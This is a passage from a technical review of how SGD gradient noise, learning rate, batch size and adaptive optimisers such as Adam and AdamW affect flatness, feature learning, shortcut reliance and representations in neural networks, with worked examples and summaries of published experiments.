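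In the example with noise variances 100 and 1, the gradients of the first hidden unit at the flattest solution have a mean square of 200 on the incoming side and 101 on the outgoing side. For the second unit, the values are 2 and 101. SGD therefore strengthens the incoming weight of the first unit and the outgoing weight of the second. At the solution with sharpness 18.7, the two sides are equal, at 142 for the first unit and 14.2 for the second, so the drift stops.

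The modified loss gives the same average change per step, because rescaling changes the penalty by exactly this difference in squared gradients. This agreement does not depend on shuffling. In a linear network with a full-rank teacher and no spare hidden units, the symmetries generate the whole manifold of minima. What Xu and colleagues assumed about SGD is therefore better justified in this case than the general derivation of the modified loss would suggest.

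The 2024 paper proves the result for a broad class of symmetries, including those of ReLU units and of the key and query matrices in attention layers. Each curve of equivalent solutions has exactly one equilibrium, and SGD moves towards it on average, unless the noise has no effect along the curve. The equilibrium can lie at infinity, as it does for the weights of a network with normalisation layers and no weight decay. The main exception is an exact fit, where the noise disappears.

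In experiments with two-layer linear networks, SGD reached the calculated equilibrium, while full-batch gradient descent from the same initial weights ended more than ten times as far out of balance. The drift can also make training more stable. In another linear model, SGD diverged when it started at a learning rate of 0.008, but not when it switched to that rate after 5,000 steps at 0.001, because the noise had moved the weights to a flatter region. From different initial weights, the sharpness instead rose slightly to the same final value.

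For ReLU networks, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang prove that all layers have the same mean squared gradient at every local minimum of the modified loss. They compare this to equipartition in physics, where heat spreads evenly over the ways a system can move. Weight decay leads instead to an equilibrium where the layers have equal squared weights. When both effects are present, the network ends up somewhere between the two equilibria.

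### Similar representations in separate networks

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang also use gradient balance to explain why separately trained networks often represent their inputs similarly. One version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that capable models converge on a shared representation of the world.

In the two-output network, the hidden representation of an input x is W₁x. In a perfect solution, W₁ can be any invertible matrix, so two networks could represent the same inputs very differently. Balanced gradients restrict W₁ᵀW₁ to a single matrix, which in the example is diagonal with entries 1.41 and 0.14. Two networks with balanced gradients therefore have the same inner products between hidden representations, and one network's representation is a rotation of the other's.

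According to the general theorem, every hidden layer of one deep linear network matches every hidden layer of another, up to a rotation and a change of scale. The networks can differ in depth and width, and a fixed invertible matrix can transform the inputs or outputs of each. The theorem assumes that both networks learn the same linear rule from data with the same label noise, have wide enough layers, use no weight decay, and reach a global minimum of the modified loss in the limit of a small learning rate. The same paper proves that the match generally fails when weight decay replaces the noise penalty.

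Two six-layer linear networks trained on randomly transformed images of handwritten digits became almost perfectly aligned with each other, and so did two tanh networks. Ziyin and colleagues also found positive but weaker alignment between two pretrained vision transformers with 86 and 300 million parameters. The transformer result is weak evidence for this mechanism, because such models are normally trained with weight decay, and two models that learn to classify the same images may resemble each other for many other reasons.

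In the linear model, every solution computes the same function. Gradient noise determines only how the network divides that function between its layers, and thereby its sharpness and hidden representations. The example also shows that two networks can share a representation that does not reflect the structure of the world. Both networks give the first input ten times as much squared weight as the second only because the label for the first output is noisier.

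### Three formulas for the drift

There are now three candidates for the slow motion of SGD along a manifold of minima:

- Wentworth's drift towards low noise, −(η/2B) ∇·Σ
- descent on the modified loss, which at a minimum is −(η/4B) ∇tr Σ
- descent on the sharpness, −(ηs²/4B) ∇tr H

On the curve uv = 1 with fresh label noise of variance s² and batches of one, where tr Σ = s² tr H = s²(u² + v²) and ∇·Σ = s²(u, v), all three formulas give the same vector,

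−(ηs²/2)(u, v)

At u = 4, v = ¼, with η = 0.1 and s = 1, the velocity is −0.2 for u and −0.0125 for v. The loss gradient cancels the component that points off the curve, and the remaining component shrinks the imbalance by 1% per step.

The agreement has two causes. First, the network has a single output with noise of constant strength, so Σ equals s²H on the curve. Second, the random kicks point across the curve while their strength changes along it, so ∇·Σ and half the gradient of tr Σ have the same component along the curve.

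With several outputs, the kicks still point across the manifold, so the low-noise drift and the modified loss still agree along it as long as the label noise is independent of the input. The sharpness formula fails if some outputs are noisier than others, because tr H weights all outputs equally while tr Σ weights each by its noise. Even with a single output, the solution with the smallest fluctuation can differ from the flattest one if the labels are noisier for some inputs than for others.

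The first two formulas give different results when kicks act along the direction in which the noise changes, as they do for a single weight on a constant loss.

| Case | Low-noise drift | Modified loss | Descent on sharpness | SGD with independent batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uv = 1, fresh label noise | towards u = v | towards u = v | towards u = v | towards u = v |
| Two outputs, noise variances 100 and 1 | towards sharpness 18.7 | towards sharpness 18.7 | towards sharpness 8 | towards sharpness 18.7 |
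| One weight, level loss, uneven noise | −D′ | −D′/2 | none | no average motion |
| Valley of varying width, constant noise | none | none | towards the wide part | towards the wide part |

In the last case, the motion comes only from the jitter across the valley, which the first two formulas leave out. The sharpness formula predicts the right direction but the wrong speed. Constant noise produces less jitter where the valley is steep, so in a valley with one steep direction the weights descend the logarithm of the curvature rather than the curvature itself.

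## Strong features, weak features and shortcuts

In the deep linear networks of the last section, gradient noise changed the weights but not the function. Noise can also change the function if it acts while the network is still learning, because it can hold some weights at zero. Chen and colleagues worked out which parts of the function are missing when a linear network learns several features at once.

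### A minimum strength

In their model, a teacher matrix maps random inputs to answers, and a two-layer student learns from a fixed set of these answers, each with a random error. The covariance between inputs and answers splits into features, each of which pairs an input pattern with an output pattern. A feature's strength s, a singular value of the covariance matrix, measures how far the output moves when the input pattern appears at unit size.

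During training, the program also adds fresh label noise of variance ζ² to each feature separately. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and equally large, and the student's two layers start out balanced and aligned with the features. The learned strength ŝ of each feature then follows its own equation:

dŝ = 2ŝ(s + ηζ²/2 − ŝ) dt + 2√(ηζ²) ŝ dW

This is the weight on the hill from stochastic collapse, written for the square of the weight. Near zero, ln ŝ changes at an average rate of 2s − ηζ², so a typical run loses the feature if

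s < ηζ²/2

With η = 0.1 and ζ² = 4, the threshold is 0.2, or about 0.21 when calculated with discrete steps and Gaussian noise. The student keeps features of strength 1.0 and 0.3, but a feature of strength 0.1 shrinks to zero, even though learning it would lower the loss.

Noise weakens the surviving features too. Their long-run average learned strength is s − ηζ²/2, which is 0.8 for the strongest feature and 0.1 for the middle one. The average overstates the middle feature's typical strength, because the density of that strength has a spike at zero and the strength is below 0.02 half the time.

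| Strength s | Time to half strength without noise, from ŝ = 0.001 | Average learned strength at η = 0.1 | Average learned strength at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 0 | 0.08 |

Without noise, the student learns all three features, but it learns the weakest one late. A noiseless run stopped at time 10 would also lack the weakest feature, so a missing weak feature is not by itself a sign of gradient noise.

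Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 reduces the threshold to 0.02, so the weakest feature can grow again. Its logarithm falls by 0.2 per unit of time at the higher rate and rises by 0.16 at the lower rate. A thousand steps at η = 0.1 cover 100 units of time and typically shrink the feature by a factor of about half a billion. Reversing this takes 125 units of time, or 12,500 steps at η = 0.01. The middle feature needs only about 500 steps to reach half its strength. A run that ends soon after the learning rate drops therefore has the two stronger features but not the weakest.

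In Chen and colleagues' simulations, students trained with more noise generalised better after the drop. This is because random errors in a finite data set create weak features that the teacher does not have, and the threshold filters them out. It also filters out genuine features of the same strength.

### Noise that fades as the network learns

The threshold depends on label noise, which disturbs every feature equally. Minibatch noise without label noise behaves differently. For a two-layer network that has learned a feature of strength s up to a level w, Corlouer and colleagues find that the variance of w grows at a rate of

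8(η/B)(s − w)²w²

This noise is zero before the network has learned anything and again when w reaches s. It peaks halfway, so a burst of noise comes shortly before the network finishes learning a feature. Near w = 0, the noise is also weaker, relative to w, for weaker features. By the same reasoning as for the hill, it could hold a feature at zero only if s were greater than B/η, so it would not hold weak features there. For batches of one and η = 0.1, the threshold is a strength of 10, at which training would be on the verge of instability anyway.

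Their experiments used a teacher with strengths 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4 and, by default, batches of one and a learning rate of 0.005. Without label noise, the strongest feature ended very close to 1.0. With label noise of variance 0.1, its final strength varied from run to run, but it did not collapse. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues, because their threshold at these settings is 0.00025, more than a thousand times smaller than the weakest feature's strength.

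The two papers disagree about where label noise moves a surviving feature. Corlouer and colleagues predict a peak slightly above s, because the drift is zero there. But under the Itô rule, noise that grows with ŝ makes the density peak below the point of zero drift. For s = 1 and ηζ² = 0.4, the drift in Chen and colleagues' equation is zero at 1.2, but the average of ŝ is 0.8 and its density peaks at 0.4.

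Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion (2024), in *SGD vs GD*, drop the assumption that each feature has its own noise. They study linear networks with one hidden layer and follow a determinant built from all the weights. In the smallest interesting case, two hidden units have incoming weights a₁ and a₂ and outgoing weights b₁ and b₂, and the determinant is the square of a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. One SGD step gives

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ → (1 − η²g²)(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

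where g is the error times the input. The same factor shrinks the imbalance in the two-weight network. When the determinant reaches zero, the two units are proportional and a single unit could replace them. Smooth gradient descent never changes the determinant, so whatever redundancy the random initial weights contain stays there. Label noise makes it decay exponentially from any starting point.

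Losing this redundancy doesn't have to change the function, since two proportional units can produce the same output as two different ones. In the theorem, a determinant of zero means only that at least one direction in the weights has vanished. If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are inputs and outputs combined, the determinant is zero from the start.

In stochastic collapse, noise in three or more directions pushed a neuron away from zero. Varre and colleagues' analysis of the singular values helps with this problem. For a network with p inputs, at most p hidden units and one output, they find that noise also drives the singular values of the first layer apart. With p hidden units, and in a common unit, noise in p directions raises the logarithm of the smallest squared singular value by p, repulsion from the other singular values lowers it by more than p − 1, and the imbalance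 between proportional gains and losses lowers it by 2. The total is below −1 for any p. Chen and colleagues treat the noise for each feature separately, which leaves out this repulsion. Nobody has fully solved the equations, so there is no general formula for which features survive.

With ordinary minibatch noise, the determinant shrinks by an amount that depends on the total noise over the run. If the network can fit its data exactly, this total is roughly proportional to the area under the loss curve, so slower convergence gives a simpler network, as it does in diagonal networks.

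### Two features, two outcomes

A shortcut is often a strong feature. Suppose a network outputs β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where x₁ describes the background of an image (the shortcut), x₂ describes the shape of the object, and each coefficient is a product of two weights. Training uses batches of one, a learning rate of 0.1 and fresh label noise of variance 4.

Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues derived the form of the threshold for features of unequal size. A feature survives only if the data's pull on it (the average of xⱼ times the remaining error) can reach 0.2mⱼ, where mⱼ is the average of xⱼ².

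In the first data set, x₁ (the background) and x₂ (the shape) are independent and each equal to 1 or −1, and the right answer is x₁ + 0.1x₂. Without label noise, the network would learn both coefficients correctly. With label noise, the background coefficient settles at an average of 0.8 and the shape coefficient goes to zero, so the network relies only on the background, which is its shortcut. On a new image with a blank background (x₁ = 0), the network trained without noise still gives the right answer, while the one trained with noise outputs zero whatever the shape.

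In the second data set, the answer y is 1 or −1. The background equals y in 80% of the examples and −y in the other 20%. The shape is faint but always right, with x₂ = 0.25y. The initial pull is 0.6 on the background and 0.25 on the shape, so the network learns the background first.

Once β₁ reaches 0.6, the average push on the background weights is zero, but individual examples still push on them. An ordinary example pushes with a strength of 0.4 and an exception with −1.6, so the exceptions supply 80% of the gradient variance. At a learning rate of 0.3 and without label noise, an ordinary example multiplies the sum of the two background weights by 1.12, and an exception multiplies it by 0.52. The geometric mean of these factors, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.96, so the shortcut typically weakens by 4% per step even though the average change is zero. For the shape weights, the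 factors are 1.03 and 1.12. Both are above 1, so every example strengthens the shape, and no sequence of batches can hold it at zero.

With only these two features, full-batch gradient descent eventually reaches the same solution, because (β₁, β₂) = (0, 4) is the only exact fit. A large network can instead keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. We can imitate this by adding a third feature that equals y on the exceptions and zero elsewhere. The coefficients (1, 0, 2) then also fit exactly.

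Gradient descent from very small initial weights chooses the fit with the smaller sum of coefficients. This sum is 3 for the shortcut with memorised exceptions and 4 for the shape, so gradient descent keeps the shortcut. Weak label noise instead minimises the sum weighted by mⱼ, which is 1.4 for the shortcut and 0.25 for the shape, so it selects the shape. Even at the noise level that removed the shape in the first data set, the coefficients now settle at averages of 0, 3.8 and 0.

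The same noise has opposite effects in the two data sets because the shape is weak in a different way in each. In the first, the shape is as prominent as the background but explains only a tenth as much of the answer. In the second, it is faint but explains every answer, and a faint input also produces little gradient noise. The inputs in Chen and colleagues' model are equally large, so its weak features are all of the first kind, which noise removes.

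The exceptions help only because the shape explains their labels. If they were mislabelled images, they would act like any other label noise and could obscure a reliable feature that explains little.

### Large steps without noise, and shortcuts without noise

Raising the learning rate strengthens gradient noise, but it can also change what a network learns when training involves no randomness. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, study a set of images in which every image contains a weak feature, such as an object's outline, and most also contain a strong one, such as a background. They prove that a small two-layer network learns the weak feature at a large learning rate but makes little progress on it at a small one. The network trained at the small rate then fails on new images that lack the strong feature.

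Their SGD goes through the examples in the same order in every epoch, and they first demonstrate the effect with a single example. The cause is overshooting. In their network, each step multiplies the weight for a feature by 1 + c(y − f), where y − f is the error and c is proportional to the learning rate and to the squared size of the feature. Suppose the output oscillates around the right answer, so that the strong weight grows by a factor of 1.5 and then shrinks by the same factor. If c = 1 for the strong feature, the errors are 0.5 and −0.33, which do not cancel. A weak feature with c = ¼ changes by factors of 1.125 and 0.917, so its weight grows by 3% in each cycle. Regular overshooting therefore favors weak features, as label noise does. The result requires the oscillation to continue, an assumption that *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) states as errors that stay bounded away from zero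 on the examples with the strong feature.

SGD can favor a shortcut without help from gradient noise. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a two-layer ReLU network trained on a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs differ. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a small fraction of the examples. The theorem uses batches with more examples than the network has inputs, so the batch gradients stay close to the full gradient. After as many steps as the network would need to learn the real rule without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and 0% where it fails.

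The network learns the shortcut rather than the real rule because a single input is simpler to use than a combination of two. The shortcut's weights grow exponentially from the start, and once the network classifies most examples confidently, learning slows while the real rule is still suppressed. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink as the number of inputs grows. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule in separate neurons while keeping the shortcut.

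### Learning rate, batch size and shortcuts in image classifiers

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic experiments, reported in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. They trained classifiers on images with a built-in shortcut and tested them on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the class. In Colored MNIST, for example, the colour of a handwritten digit matches its class in 97.5% of the training images. In Double MNIST, a bright digit is the shortcut for classifying a dim one beside it, and in MNIST-CIFAR, a digit is the shortcut for classifying a photograph. Most runs used plain SGD at a constant learning rate, without weight decay, until training accuracy reached 100%.

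Accuracy on the test images generally rose with the learning rate. The table gives the lowest and highest average accuracy in each sweep. These may not come from the lowest and highest learning rates.

| Data set | Network | Exceptions in training | Test accuracy across learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 2.5% | 68.3–91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | fully connected | 2.5% | 72.7–76.1% |
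| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 2.5% | 42.0–95.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 10% | 35.2–47.8% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 10% | 26.2–47.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | fully connected | 25% | 35.2–35.4% |

The effect is large in deep convolutional networks and small or absent in fully connected ones. It was also modest in the most realistic test, where Barsbey and colleagues used AdamW to fine-tune a pretrained vision transformer on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour and gender are correlated. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

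These results fit the second data set above, where the reliable feature explains the exceptions. Barsbey and colleagues chose tasks like this, where the reliable feature always predicts the training label and the shortcut sometimes fails. So their experiments do not test the case where noise should remove a reliable feature that explains only a little.

The learning-rate experiments also do not isolate gradient noise. A higher learning rate makes the noise matter more, but it also causes overshooting, makes the weights grow faster and changes how long a run takes to reach 100% accuracy. Varying the batch size isolates the noise better, because it leaves the learning rate unchanged. With a ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 90.3% across batch sizes that apparently ran from 100 down to 3. The lowest accuracy matches the result for batches of 100 at a low learning rate,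 which suggests that smaller batches helped. On MNIST-CIFAR, accuracy ranged from 26.0% to 46.2%, nearly as wide a range as changing the learning rate produced. Changing the momentum gave similar ranges, but higher momentum in its usual form also acts like a higher learning rate.

Even the batch-size result has another possible explanation. Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit of high learning rates to overconfidence. Early in training, the network relies on the shortcut and gets the exceptions wrong. As its weights grow quickly, its outputs become more extreme, and the cross-entropy loss heavily penalises confident mistakes on the exceptions. Suppose there are two classes, 2.5% of the examples are exceptions, and the network favours the shortcut's answer by a margin of k. The exceptions supply about 7% of the total push on the outputs at k = 1, but 79% at k = 5, because the network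 then has almost nothing left to learn from the other examples.

This reweighting changes the average gradient, so it would also happen without any noise. Smaller batches could also trigger it, because their gradients have larger squares, which add to the length of the weights. Barsbey and colleagues report that test accuracy correlated very strongly with the largest share of the loss that came from the exceptions at any point in training. They say that at a low learning rate the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

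They also trained with an optimiser that explicitly searches for flat minima. Its best accuracy on Colored MNIST was 91.0%, close to that of a high learning rate, but on MNIST-CIFAR it reached only 34.1%, against 47.5% for a high learning rate. Flatness alone therefore does not explain the benefit of a high learning rate. In another experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 and lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 at different times. A thousand steps at the high rate gave almost the entire gain in test accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a longer high-rate phase kept helping well beyond that point, so early reweighting and slow collapse may both contribute.

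The published sweeps don't include full-batch training at the same high learning rates, which would show how much of the benefit remains without gradient noise. They also don't add noise at a low learning rate to test how much of the benefit noise can produce by itself.

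## Gradient noise in the training of large networks

Full-batch training has no gradient noise, so it should give a different result from SGD if that noise determines what an image classifier learns. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradients and changed the procedure in stages until it matched SGD.

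| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, SGD's settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer, higher learning rate | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same with the penalty on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

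The first SGD and full-batch runs each passed over the data 300 times, which took 117,000 steps for SGD but only 300 for full-batch training. Training the full-batch run for longer and clipping its gradient (capping its length) closed about nine tenths of the initial gap, so much of that gap had little to do with noise.

The penalty that closed the rest of the gap is the one in the modified loss, computed over fixed blocks of images. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty lowered accuracy slightly, to 93.75%, so larger steps alone do not explain the last gain. Adding the penalty to SGD made no significant difference, as expected if SGD already behaves as though the penalty were part of its loss.

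These runs still flipped and cropped the images at random. Geiping and colleagues therefore prepared ten fixed versions of every image in advance, so the only randomness left in full-batch training was in the initial weights. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% accuracy, and SGD reached 95.20%.

The experiment shows that high accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not require random motion. However, it removed only the random fluctuations and kept their average effect through a penalty that includes the gradient variance between the blocks. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the modified loss than against an effect of gradient noise. Equal accuracy also does not imply that the networks learned the same function, because a shortcut that works on the training images usually works on validation images from the same source.

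Simple random noise did not reproduce the effect of minibatches. In the original 300-step setting, additive noise lowered full-batch accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, and multiplicative noise raised it only to 79.25%. In *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD*, Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus (2024) added Gaussian noise to minibatch gradients. This noise was equally strong in all directions and larger than the gradients. They kept its strength constant across batch sizes, and small batches still gave better accuracy on ImageNet after 72,000 steps. This suggests that the shape of minibatch noise matters as well as its strength. However, for a fixed number of steps, training with larger batches also makes more passes over the data (about seven for batches of 128), so memorisation may contribute.

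### Training in a single pass

Language models usually train on most of their text only once. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared this single-pass training with repeated passes over a small data set. They trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on web text, and a ResNet-18 on five million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. For the repeated passes they used about 100 million tokens of text or 50,000 images.

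With repeated data, large batches reduced the loss faster at first, but small batches eventually overtook them. In a single pass through the data, large batches had the lower loss at every number of steps. The same was true of an image classifier trained on ImageNet for ten passes, with the images randomly altered to imitate a single pass.

Vyas and colleagues tested whether small batches had led the language model to a different and worse solution or had added scatter around the same path. They raised the batch size from 64 to 512 after 2,880 steps, 60% of the run. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used batches of 512 from the start, though it lagged by some steps.

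They also compared the networks' functions, measuring the distance between two networks as half the sum of the absolute differences between their output probabilities. Before they reduced the noise, a network was farther from a low-noise network with the same loss than two low-noise networks with different random starts were from each other. Afterward, the two distances were about the same.

This is good evidence that gradient noise has little lasting effect on the average predictions of such models, but weaker evidence about its effect on rare inputs. A heuristic that matters on one input in a thousand can change the average distance by at most 0.001, and ordinary variation between random starts can hide a change of that size. The language-model run also lasted only about 4,800 steps, which may be too short for slow movement along a manifold of minima.

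Vyas and colleagues prove that, for a quadratic loss with constant noise, the average path of SGD equals the path of gradient descent. Assuming constant noise rules out any noise-induced drift, so their argument depends on their experiments. They also find that weight decay can improve single-pass training, so a preference among solutions can still help when the data never repeat.

### How sign-based methods change the physics

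Developers usually train language models with Adam or AdamW, which divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. SignSGD is a simpler method that keeps only the sign:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η sign(ĝₖ)

Take a single weight whose batch gradient is Gaussian with mean L′ and standard deviation s. The average of the sign is then erf(L′/(√2 s)), where the error function erf rises smoothly from −1 to 1. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* derives the corresponding SDE:

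dθ = −e dt + √(η(1 − e²)) dW, with e = erf(L′/(√2 s))

If L′ = 0.1 and s = 1, the batch gradient has the right sign 54% of the time, and the average of the sign is 0.08. Doubling the noise halves this average, but each step still has length η. In SGD, doubling the noise leaves the drift unchanged and doubles the random kicks. When noise dominates the gradient, the SDE for SignSGD simplifies to

dθ = −√(2/π) (L′/s) dt + √η dW

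In SignSGD, the noise strength s appears in the drift instead of the random term, which removes some of the effects found for SGD. On a flat loss, SignSGD moves a weight left or right by the learning rate η with equal probability, however s varies. If walls confine the weight, its long-run density is therefore uniform, whereas under SGD the density is proportional to 1/D, where D is the diffusion coefficient.

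SignSGD and Adam also change collapse. Near the top of the hill where noise is proportional to the weight, the gradient and its noise shrink together, so their ratio stays constant. If the noise is Gaussian, SignSGD therefore keeps moving the weight away from zero. If instead most batches push the weight inwards and a few push it strongly outwards, SignSGD moves it inwards, because it ignores the size of each push. Adam also scales small gradients back up, unless they fall below ε, a small constant in its denominator. This fits Ramachandran and Sra's conclusion that weight decay drives mergers of units under AdamW.

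In the two-weight network, SignSGD loses the preference for the flat solution. While u and v are positive, each step moves both by η in the same direction, so u − v stays constant. Weights near u = 4, v = ¼ therefore stay near there despite label noise. Adam averages squared gradients over many steps, so its rescaling does not follow the fast jitter. A direct calculation for Adam with a small learning rate and no momentum shows that u − v shrinks by a fraction of about η²/2 per step, regardless of the label-noise variance.

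### AdamW, noise floors and batch size

AdamW keeps a running average M of the gradient and another, V, of its square. With weight decay ρ, and leaving out ε and some small corrections, the SDE in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* becomes

dθ = −(M/√V) dt − ρθ dt

dM = a₁(∇L − M) dt + a₁√(ηC) dW

dV = a₂((∇L)² + diag C − V) dt

The constants a₁ and a₂ set how fast the averages M and V change, with β₁ = 1 − ηa₁ and β₂ = 1 − ηa₂ in the usual notation. Gradient noise perturbs the weights through M. It also shortens their steps by increasing V, which settles at the squared gradient plus the gradient variance.

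The consequences appear in the noise floor, the excess loss that remains after long training at a fixed learning rate. The variances derived in the paper give the following floors for a valley of curvature h with its minimum at zero, with numbers calculated for η = 0.01, h = 1 and ρ = 0.1.

| Optimiser | Noise floor | s = 1 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | ηs²/4 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| SignSGD | about 0.31ηs | 0.0031 | 0.031 |
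| Adam | ηs/4 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| AdamW | ηhs / (4(h + ρs)) | 0.0023 | 0.0125 |

Increasing the noise tenfold raises the floor a hundredfold under SGD but only tenfold under SignSGD and Adam. Under AdamW, the floor never exceeds ηh/(4ρ). SignSGD remains stable even when the noise has infinite variance. For one such distribution, the constant in its drift falls only from 0.80 to 0.71, whereas SGD would diverge.

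AdamW's limit depends on the minimum being at zero, where weight decay pulls the weight in the right direction. If the minimum is at θ*, setting the average drift to zero gives a mean weight of

hθ* / (h + ρs)

For θ* = 1 and the values in the table, the mean is 0.91 at s = 1 and 0.5 at s = 10, so AdamW shrinks weights with noisy gradients more than others. The difference comes from the rescaling of the gradient, since the decay is the same for every weight.

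The rescaling also changes how the learning rate should grow with the batch size. For SGD, the SDE stays the same if the learning rate and batch size grow by the same factor. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* shows that for adaptive methods, when noise dominates the gradient, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. Over k steps, the mean displacement has size kηL′/s and the variance is kη², where η is the learning rate, L′ is the slope of the loss and s is the standard deviation of the gradient noise. A batch four times as large halves s, so doubling η and taking a quarter as many steps keeps both quantities the same.

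*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* derives the same rule for η by requiring that the bound on the final loss stay the same. Its rule also increases weight decay by the same factor as η and changes the running averages less than the earlier rule does. If β₂ is 0.99 and the batch grows sixteenfold, it lowers β₂ to 0.96 rather than 0.84. Experiments on a language model with 160 million parameters suggested that the smaller change may work better.

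### Weights whose length does not matter

In networks with normalisation layers, the length r of the weights does not affect the output, but it affects how fast their direction changes. Doubling r halves the gradient and also halves the angle by which a step of a given size turns the weights. The effective learning rate is therefore η/r², where η is the learning rate.

Let Q be the mean squared length of the batch gradient at r = 1, including both the full gradient and the noise. Since each gradient step is perpendicular to the weights, SGD with weight decay changes their squared length on average as follows:

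r² → (1 − ηρ)²r² + η²Q/r²

For small ηρ, decay removes about 2ηρr² per step and the batch gradient adds η²Q/r². The two balance at

r⁴ = ηQ/(2ρ), which gives η/r² = √(2ηρ/Q)

In this balance, each step turns the weights by an angle of about √(2ηρ), regardless of the noise strength. For η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0005, this is 0.01 radians. A larger batch weakens the outward push, so the weights shrink until each step again turns them by that angle. More of the turning then comes from descent and less from random motion. Reaching the balance takes on the order of 1/(4ηρ) steps, or 5,000 here.

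Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, compare this balance to an ideal gas. Weight decay corresponds to pressure and r²/2 to volume. The temperature T is half the effective learning rate times the noise variance per direction. If noise dominates the gradient and there are d weights, the balance takes the form of the gas law:

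ρ · r²/2 = ((d − 1)/2) · T

They tested the analogy on a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, training it on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many combinations of η and ρ. The noise variance changed mainly with the product ηρ, whereas an ideal gas requires it to be constant. With the measured variance, the formula predicted the length of the weight vector well, except at high learning rates and strong decay. There the full gradient, which the formula leaves out, also pushed the weights outwards.

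A less obvious prediction concerns entropy, a logarithmic measure of how widely the weights spread in the long run. Its derivative with respect to ln η, minus its derivative with respect to ln ρ, should equal (d − 1)/2. The measurements agreed with this prediction to within about 3%.

Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, explains this success without assuming equilibrium. Suppose a second run starts from the first run's weights scaled up by √α, with α times the learning rate and 1/α times the decay. Decay shrinks the weights by the same factor in both runs. The second run's gradient is √α times smaller, but its learning rate is α times larger, so its steps are √α times longer, as its weights are. Given the same batches, the two runs therefore make identical predictions at every step. Their weights differ only in length, which adds ((d − 1)/2) ln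 α to the entropy. The relation therefore holds for corresponding stationary states whether or not they resemble thermal equilibrium.

Itin also tested for equilibrium by measuring how much the curvature along a step changes from the step's start to its end. In equilibrium, training would look statistically the same backwards, and because reversing a step flips the sign of this change, the average change would be zero. In convolutional networks the average was not zero, at least over the observed stretches of training.

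Itin's symmetry also matters for experiments on learning rates. For normalised weights, multiplying the learning rate by ten and dividing the weight decay by ten eventually has no effect on the function the network computes. If the weight decay and Q stay fixed, multiplying the learning rate by ten raises the effective rate by a factor of only √10.

### The room around a solution

A fixed learning rate usually leaves the loss above its minimum. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, describe the result as a compromise between a low average loss U and a high entropy S, in which SGD minimises the free energy

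F = U − TS

They kept the weights at a fixed length and trained a small and a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10. At each learning rate they measured U, estimated S from 1,000 successive snapshots of the weights, and took the slope dU/dS as the temperature. In the small network, which could not fit every image, the temperature rose smoothly with the learning rate. In the large network, it fell towards zero at low learning rates as the fit improved and the noise faded.

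The slopes of U and TS match by the definition of temperature, so the test is whether a single temperature makes F lowest at the observed state and whether that temperature rises with the learning rate. In the large network, the noise shrank more slowly than the full gradient, roughly as the gradient to the power 0.78. The two were closer to proportional with fewer training images.

Even when the noise is equally strong everywhere, training is more likely to end at solutions surrounded by a large volume of low-loss weights. This gives a rival explanation of why trained networks are simple, one that doesn't require state-dependent noise. If simple functions occupy more of weight space than complicated ones, even randomly chosen weights would be more likely to produce them.

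The two-weight network shows how this can happen. If u and v are drawn at random between −2 and 2, the product uv, which determines the function, has a probability of about 1.7% of being within 0.01 of zero and about 0.35% of being within 0.01 of one. The zero function, which needs no neurons, is about five times as likely because its solutions form two crossing lines, and the product is close to zero over a large area near the crossing. Stochastic collapse leads to the same function, so finding small subnetworks after training does not distinguish between the two explanations.

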